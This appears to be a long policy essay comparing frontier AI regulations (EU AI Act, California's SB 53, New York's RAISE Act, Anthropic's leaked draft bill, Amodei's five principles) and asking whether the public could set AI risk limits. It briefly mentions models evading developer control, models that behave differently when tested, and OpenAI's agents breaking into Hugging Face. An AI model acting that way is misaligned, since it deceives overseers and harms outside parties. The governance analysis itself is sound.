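The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that lawmakers set themselves. The threshold determines which developers have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing severe risks, but not which abilities are too dangerous. The European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, requires its signatories always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory defines its own risk levels, mostly by capability, and its own criteria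 for accepting a risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can test a model, order changes, take it off the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1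 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer decides which capabilities would create that risk. It may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In September 2026 California added laws on AI auditors. Better auditors can show more reliably whether a company followed its framework, but the company still decides what the framework says.

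New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar requirements on large developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups with the other two as a transparency measure.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

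The table compares these instruments with the two proposals that Anthropic and its chief executive made that autumn.

| Instrument | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The developer | The developer and any reviewers it invites | None from outside |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Lawmakers set the computing threshold; developers set capability thresholds | The Commission's AI Office | Changes, withdrawal from the market, fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
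| California's SB 53 | Lawmakers define a catastrophe; developers set capability thresholds | State authorities | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | An office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | The developer | An external auditor and a board committee | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The developer, though the bill sets the bar for government action | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge can suspend the model |
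| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | A qualified government agency | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Regulators can block training, internal use or release |

The state laws formalise self-regulation, because developers still choose their own thresholds. A developer that publishes a framework and ignores it now breaks the law, and an employee who reports this has legal protection, but a state can't easily punish a developer for promising too little. Companies have also limited what they promise by writing separate frameworks for legal compliance. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and Calvin complained that it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also published a separate framework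 for its legal duties. The law therefore enforces these frameworks, while the thresholds that people usually discuss are in other documents that remain voluntary.

The EU's system is closer to regulation because the Commission can reject a developer's assessment of its own risks and order it to do more. How close depends on how often the Commission uses these powers, which it has had for only a few months. Rost also reports criticism that industry had better access than civil society groups to the drafting of the Code.

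### The bill that leaked

Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before it could block a model, and no other federal body could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

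California's SB 53 uses these figures to define the disasters a developer must plan for, so a high figure exempts only smaller dangers from the planning. The draft bill uses the same figures to limit when the government may intervene, and the word "imminent" limits it further. A model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping to kill a million people within a few years would cause 10,000 deaths on average, but a judge might well decide that the danger is not imminent.

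The bill also reverses the burden of proof that developers accept. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI first rated its models High, the companies acted because they could not show that a model was safe. Under the draft, the government would have had to prove in court that a model was dangerous, using tests that Anthropic had found too weak to settle that question.

Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the department would also have to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not have to defer to that explanation. The bill would require the judge to weigh the harm to the developer but not the danger to the public. It would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and apparently stop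 states from suspending a model. Calvin concluded that it would protect people less than existing law does. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft fell short of Anthropic's June proposals, which had opposed overriding state law without a rigorous federal regime. *Mother Jones* objected that the bill left out other harms, such as fraud carried out with AI.

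Anthropic's spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave a stronger defence. He thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would give an agency broad power to write rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. Bullock noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse these powers. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export restrictions.

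Court review is a reasonable protection against such abuse, but the draft did not also need such a high bar. Congress could let an agency suspend a model for, say, 14 days on reasonable suspicion and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The company would lose two weeks of sales if the agency was wrong, and the government would not have to wait until a disaster was imminent.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill at the other extreme in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release, or pay $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". But for a company of Anthropic's size, the fine would be less than 1 per cent of daily revenue.

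### Amodei's five principles

Within weeks of the leak, one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists publicly promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state law, according to Semafor reporting summarised in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In his reply to Calvin, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. He also recalled that he had argued in June for giving the government power to block releases, when few people supported the idea.

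His essay of 30 November then went well beyond the draft. It proposes five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and reports serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
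- Embedded evaluators: outsiders work inside each company with access close to that of an employee.
- A speed limit: for the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Pacing: regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth is an if-then commitment written into law. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, and he wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his example is the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and he proposes no threshold values. Federal law would be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas. Complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

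Amodei's main argument for mandatory rules is that a single careless company could endanger everyone, as in aviation or medicines. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". That position is hard to reconcile with the October draft, in which the developer wrote the safety framework and the government could rarely act. He may have changed his mind, or the policy staff may have drafted what they thought a Republican Congress would pass.

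Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. He can't see how a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game, and he takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework as proof that even a willing company will write one document for the law and another for itself. A threshold set by an agency would largely avoid this problem because a company couldn't weaken it, though the company could still dispute whether its model had crossed it.

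Other critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hurt its rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025. UA.News reports a reply by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that an industry usually captures its regulator slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the companies. The scope of the rules also counts against the charge. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose research budget exceeds $1 billion, so smaller firms would be exempt. The leaked bill is better evidence of capture, but of a different kind, because Anthropic circulated it privately and it would have weakened the government's power over every large developer.

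OpenAI also proposed tiers of capability in a statement the same day, but it did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It suggested measuring a model's general ability by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. If each company measures itself in its own way, they can all adopt the same threshold and still be held to different standards, so somebody has to set the method of measurement as well as the threshold.

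### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit them in September 2026. They are usually compared to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators who see internal data can catch what a published report leaves out, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's research had sped up.

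Unlike bank supervisors, embedded evaluators don't represent an authority that can order changes, and the company they evaluate decides what to show them and what to redact. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given evaluators quite the employee-like access it promised, largely because both have trade secrets to protect. That concern is legitimate, and a law could address it better than a private agreement by making evaluators liable for leaks and giving an agency the final say on access.

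A second conflict of interest arises when companies pay their evaluators. The October draft would allow this as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Bullock objected that the draft did not require the government to license evaluators. Without licensing, he expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

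Suppose that a model should fail, and that each of five evaluators has a 10 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that can quietly try all five has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one wrongful pass (1 − 0.9⁵). Licensing would help by excluding the worst evaluators, but it would help more if the agency assigned an evaluator to each company or made companies disclose every evaluation they had commissioned.

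Under Ball's own proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies could compete with different approaches, and the government would oversee them to prevent a race to the bottom. However, protection from liability reduces the share of the harm that a developer bears, so the certifiers would have to make up for its lost incentive to prevent misuse. Amodei's plan would keep developers liable as well as regulating them.

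### Who may change the rule, and how much risk is too much

Rost suggests borrowing an approach from the US Food and Drug Administration. A company that wants to sell a medical device whose software will keep changing can agree with the agency in advance on a range of acceptable changes. The company can then make those changes without a new review, but needs one for any other change. Similarly, a frontier AI developer could propose its thresholds, its tests and the kinds of revision it expects to make, and an agency would approve them together.

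This arrangement would keep most of what Karnofsky wanted. The developer could improve a test or tighten a safeguard immediately, and would need permission only to loosen a rule or raise a threshold. Anthropic could not have narrowed its insider protections eight days before they took effect unless the agency agreed with its reasons. Rost warns that the arrangement would stop working if models learned to behave differently when tested, since the agency would then be approving limits that nobody could check.

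Regulators could instead set the acceptable level of risk and leave developers to show that they meet it. Developers would still control the technical details, such as which test to use as a proxy for each ability, and could change them as models changed. None of the instruments in the table quite does this. SB 53 and the October draft both specify how bad a harm has to be, but describe its likelihood only with words such as "material" and "imminent". One developer could read "material" as a chance of one in a hundred a year and another as one in ten thousand, and both could claim to comply. The EU's Code lets its signatories set their own criteria for accepting a risk.

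Developers mostly have the technical knowledge needed to estimate how likely a harm is, and regulators mostly lack it. Deciding what likelihood is acceptable does not require that knowledge, and developers have no better claim to make that decision than the people who would suffer the harm.

Whoever sets the thresholds, a regulator would still have to judge whether a developer's evidence was good enough, which requires expertise and authority. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise and tests some frontier models before release. But Rost rates it as failing on the power to correct a developer, because it cannot demand access to a model, require changes or stop a release.

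## Could the public decide which dangers matter and how much risk to accept?

The people who would suffer from a badly chosen threshold have a good claim to help choose it. STS scholars have long defended that claim, and they most often cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting of biologists as their example.

### What the biologists left out

In February 1975, leading molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how to proceed safely with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Researchers had voluntarily paused some of these experiments. The biologists worried mainly about accidents, such as a gut bacterium carrying a cancer gene escaping from a laboratory and colonising people. They chose containment, with four levels of physical barriers and three of biological ones, and the research resumed.

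Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha set out the STS objection in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), when scientists were planning a gene editing summit similar to Asilomar. They argued that the biologists at Asilomar reduced the question to the risks they knew best, so everyone else had to defer to them. The organisers kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda. The participants barely discussed ecology and ignored patents and the effects on farmers. They also left out the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. Most were American, a few were European, and none came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

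Jasanoff and colleagues think the questions that Asilomar had excluded returned in the long fight over genetically modified crops, which included boycotts, wrecked research plots and a World Trade Organization case. In *Taking responsibility*, written for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) concludes that this kind of self-regulation wins acquiescence for a while but eventually leads to distrust.

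Asilomar also has defenders. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) examines the first federal guidelines on recombinant DNA and concludes that scientists can regulate themselves. The biologists' record on the hazard they chose is good, since no escaped recombinant bacterium has caused the epidemic they feared. Critics mostly accept this, but they object that a good answer about accidents was treated as an answer to every other question. That objection is harder to prove, because nobody knows whether a broader meeting in 1975 would have made Europeans more willing to accept genetically modified maize.

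Capability thresholds have had a similar history so far. A small group of experts chose the hazards, and containment is again the main remedy. OpenAI's rule of tracking only abilities it can measure also resembles the biologists' reason for ignoring deliberate release.

### Opening up and closing down

In 2008 Andy Stirling, who helped to reconstruct Collingridge's ideas, distinguished assessments that close down a choice from those that open it up. The first kind ends in a single recommendation that decision-makers can adopt and defend. The second lays out several options and explains which assumptions or values favour each. Stirling did not equate opening up with public participation. Asking a citizens' panel to approve one plan closes down the choice, while a technical analyst can open it up by reporting how the answer changes with each assumption.

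A capability threshold is designed to limit debate, because a developer with a worrying test result needs a quick yes or no. The time for wider debate is earlier, when the developer decides which abilities should have a threshold. Developers publish their final list but rarely the dangers they considered and rejected, so outsiders usually can't see that there was a choice. Persuasion is an exception, because one company publicly removed it from its list and another added it within months.

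### Who decided about persuasion?

Persuasion was one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI removed it in April 2025, it said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could follow. OpenAI has signed the European Code of Practice, which covers manipulation, so it has to assess that risk for European regulators even though its own framework does not track it.

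OpenAI's published framework does not mention consulting the public about removing persuasion from its tracked categories. Google DeepMind credited its collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government. Hundreds of organisations and individuals took part in drafting the European Code, the only one of the three processes that outsiders could formally join. The Code did include manipulation, but this is weak evidence that public participation made the difference, because Google DeepMind also included it without such a process.

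Researchers can at least test for persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. Such experiments measure the danger more directly than tests of help with biological weapons do, because researchers can let the AI do what they are worried about.

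Persuasion therefore passes OpenAI's test of being measurable, but it less clearly passes the test of severity, which the company defines by deaths and financial damage. Somebody who used AI to swing a national election might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial loss. Many citizens would still rank that among the worst things AI could do, and an election is difficult to rerun. Persuasion researchers can estimate how many votes a model might shift, but they have no special authority on whether a stolen election is as bad as a thousand deaths, a question OpenAI settled when it defined severe harm.

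OpenAI may still have been right to choose rules about particular uses, such as political campaigns. These can be more precise than a safeguard that blocks persuasive writing, which would also block a great deal of harmless work by charities, advertisers and public health agencies. But this is an argument about which safeguards to use, and OpenAI could have made it while continuing to track how persuasive its models are.

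### Dangers with no threshold

Job loss has no threshold in any of the three policies compared earlier, although experts take it seriously. Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on the labour market and on human autonomy alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Ordinary people seem to care about jobs even more than experts do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. In every demographic group, jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilise people, and existential risk was the least likely. Australians surveyed for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) worried most about jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. Both surveys served campaigners, and the themes that move people to act are not always the ones they would rank first after thinking about it.

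Experts outside the companies would also write a different list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold touches on false information, but none of the three policies has a threshold specifically for the centralisation of power.

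Developers can reasonably reply that capability triggers are poorly suited to job loss. A trigger works when harm arrives suddenly, tests can detect the danger in advance, and the developer can prevent it. The danger that a model could help someone make a pathogen fits that description. Unemployment builds up over years through the decisions of thousands of employers, and a model that does well on an accounting test might displace many accountants or hardly any. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues more generally that capability criteria fit badly with risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

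The reply rules out only triggers based on capability. American states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment passes a set rate. That rule takes effect only after the harm has begun. Waiting that long would be reckless with a pandemic but is reasonable with job loss, because help that arrives after the first layoffs is still useful. A government could write a similar rule for occupations that AI disrupts. A developer's safety policy is probably the wrong place for it, since the developer controls neither hiring nor benefits.

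### Separating the limit from the test

Choosing which dangers count is a separate decision from choosing how much of each to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a way to make the second decision without asking non-specialists to interpret test results. Somebody first sets a risk threshold, which limits harm rather than ability. Experts then model how an AI system could cause that harm, and work out which capability would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. That capability becomes the threshold that developers test for.

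Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. They mention public consultation, citing its use by American nuclear regulators in 1983. A regulator or legislature could go further than they do and let a citizens' assembly recommend the thresholds, using the same method.

As an invented example of the derivation, suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Without the AI model, expected deaths are 20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 a year. Suppose also that the public will accept at most 20 extra expected deaths a year from the model. If the model multiplies each group's chance of success by u, the extra deaths are 200 × (u − 1), so u can be at most 1.1. Experts would then look for the test result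 that corresponds to an uplift of 1.1.

The allowed uplift depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows well. The same limit of 20 deaths allows an uplift of 2 if there are 2 attempts a year, but only 1.01 if there are 200.

| Attempts a year | Deaths expected without the model | Highest uplift if the public accepts 2 extra deaths | If it accepts 20 | If it accepts 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
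| 2 | 20 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 20 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

Cutting the expert estimate of attempts from 20 to 2 loosens the threshold exactly as much as raising the public's limit from 20 deaths to 200. Experts could therefore undo the public's decision by changing an assumption, perhaps without intending to. Publishing a table like this one would make such a change visible, which is what Stirling meant by opening up.

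The calculation also depends on safeguards and on how many groups attempt an attack. If misuse filters stopped nine in ten attackers from getting any help, the extra deaths would fall to a tenth, and a model with an uplift of 2 would stay within the limit of 20. Without filters, if the model led 5 per cent more groups to attempt an attack, the highest acceptable uplift would drop from 1.1 to about 1.05.

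It may be impossible to test whether a model has reached the derived threshold. In the laboratory trial described earlier, 6.6 per cent of the novices without AI succeeded. An uplift of 1.1 would raise that to about 7.3 per cent, and a trial would need roughly 23,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A company that wants to launch can also easily skew its risk estimate by choosing the convenient end of every range. For such reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds for now, but not determine them. They suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that no one person can control the combined estimate. This would help less if the assessors shared a bias. If five of them each estimated their own step 20 per cent too low, the combined estimate would be about a third of the true figure.

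### What the limit has to specify

In this example, twenty expected deaths a year means an extra 0.2 per cent chance, every year, of an attack that kills 10,000 people. In most years nobody would die. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. According to the research that Koessler and colleagues review, the yearly likelihood that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The 0.2 per cent chance in the invented example is 2,000 times the highest of these, for an event ten times as deadly. The comparison is a little unfair because such limits usually cover one kind of site or activity, whereas people all over the world would use the model. Still, before voting on the limit, an assembly should see it both as expected deaths and as the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack.

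Even experts have found no technical answer to how much risk is acceptable, as the 100,000-fold range in their limits suggests. Some regulators have studied the risks people already take, such as driving, and most have copied limits from other industries. Neither method transfers easily to AI. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, but people can't opt out of a pandemic that AI helped cause.

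Somebody also has to decide which harms the limit covers, and this can matter more than the limit's numerical value. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a rule that counts only direct effects. It would include people harmed by criminals with a model's help, but not workers who lose their jobs to AI. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapons project that takes three years.

The baseline is another choice that looks technical. If each new model may raise the risk to 1.1 times the level its predecessor left, ten models in a row could raise expected deaths from 200 a year to about 519 while all complying with the rule. An assembly that accepted 20 extra deaths a year probably wouldn't expect the rule to allow more than 300 extra. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses the boiling frog as an image for this problem.

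STS scholars would attack the whole arrangement over these choices. If experts pick the harms, the period and the baseline, the public only fills in one number in a formula that experts designed. Jasanoff and colleagues make much the same complaint about citizens' juries and consensus panels, which they regard as one-off events that rarely reach poor or marginalised people and whose agenda experts fix in advance. They prefer a model that the US National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which analysts and the public keep returning to the original questions as experience accumulates. An assembly on AI could follow this model by choosing the harms before discussing any numbers, and by meeting again after a few years to reconsider both.

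### What people say they would accept

No citizens' assembly or deliberative poll seems to have set a limit on AI risk or chosen a capability threshold yet, and AI developers have not asked for such a process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for consulting the public on acceptable risk. Most of the evidence on public views comes from ordinary surveys.

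The most relevant survey is Australian. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers that he and his colleagues at the University of Queensland received from 933 people:

- 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
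- Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives.

The aviation answer is the weakest evidence, because almost anyone would ask for that much safety when the question mentions no trade-off. Noetel's headline figure also needs care, because it averages in a small chance of an enormous disaster, while respondents may have been thinking of everyday failures. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times higher means about 600,000 expected deaths a year.

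The questions about delay and about a 1 per cent risk are better, because each offered something valuable in exchange. If the answers are even roughly right, the risk that many people would accept is well below current estimates. The forecasters Noetel cites put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Half of the Australians would have refused a 2 per cent risk.

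Other surveys suggest that such answers are fragile. In 2026, 64 per cent of Australians told the Lowy Institute that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but only 46 per cent said so to the Safe AI Campaign. Almost all of the Lowy Institute's respondents chose a side, so the gap may largely reflect whether people had a middle option. Americans are more divided than the Queensland results suggest. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), 49.5 per cent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits. This is compatible with the Queensland results, because a person can be glad that AI exists and still refuse a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

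People may also not act on what they tell pollsters. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27 per cent may have answered without much thought, and others may think politicians can do nothing about it. Researchers can't distinguish these groups from a survey, but they could ask members of an assembly to explain their views.

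Developers have consulted the public on matters other than risk limits. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for how a chatbot should behave. Work on risk limits has involved a narrower group. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop, both for people from universities, industry, civil society and government.

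*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a suitable design, a hypothetical assembly of 100 British citizens chosen by lottery to match the population in age, gender, education, home ownership and region. They would spend 60 hours, over six full days and four evenings, hearing from experts and interested groups and then deliberating on how Britain should deal with the risks of AI persuasion. The government would promise a public reply. Such an assembly could have shown OpenAI and Google DeepMind which of them the public agreed with.

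### Speed, secrecy, expertise and borders

Speed is the weakest obstacle to letting the public set the risk limit. A limit of twenty expected deaths a year stays the same whichever model a company releases next, so an assembly could agree on it in a few months and leave experts to update the threshold derived from it as often as needed. Speed is a bigger obstacle for new kinds of danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, somebody had to stop them within days, before any assembly could have met.

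Secrecy affects the experts' part more than the public's. Governments know most about how many groups are attempting attacks, and companies know most about what their models can do, but an assembly doesn't need this information to decide how many deaths are too many. Publishing both the limit and the threshold could reveal a secret estimate, however. If a government announced a limit of 20 additional deaths a year and an uplift threshold of 1.1, anyone could divide 20 by 0.1 and learn that it expects 200 deaths a year from biological attacks. To keep that estimate secret, it would have to publish a range or let auditors with security clearance confirm that the threshold matched the limit.

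People without technical training can misjudge a new technology. Rahwan and colleagues point out that many people oppose genetically modified food absolutely while understanding very little about it, and that people predict their own future feelings badly, even in familiar situations. Jasanoff and colleagues argue that public opposition mostly reflects a disagreement with experts about how to live with a technology, which more facts would not resolve. Each explanation probably fits some people. Deliberation can help show which one applies, because 60 hours of evidence should change opinions that rest on a misunderstanding but mostly not those that rest on values.

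National borders are the hardest obstacle. In 2011, Germany's national Ethics Council split 13 to 11 in favour of allowing some genetic testing of embryos, and parliament permitted it under strict conditions. That national decision worked reasonably well because the clinics were in Germany, but a pathogen made with an American model's help could spread anywhere. None of the twelve companies with frontier safety policies is Australian, so the 933 people in the Queensland survey could not vote in the countries that could regulate those companies directly. Governments can also make decisions that affect foreigners without consulting them. The American export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied to "any foreign national", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

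A national public might choose a generous limit because most of the victims would live elsewhere. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If they accepted 20 extra American deaths a year, and the deaths fell evenly across the world, they would be accepting 500 in total, 480 of them abroad. In the example with 20 attempts a year, the highest acceptable uplift would rise from 1.1 to 3.5. Without a treaty, other countries could not force Americans to choose differently. But an American assembly could decide to count deaths wherever they happened, and the limit would return to 1.1.
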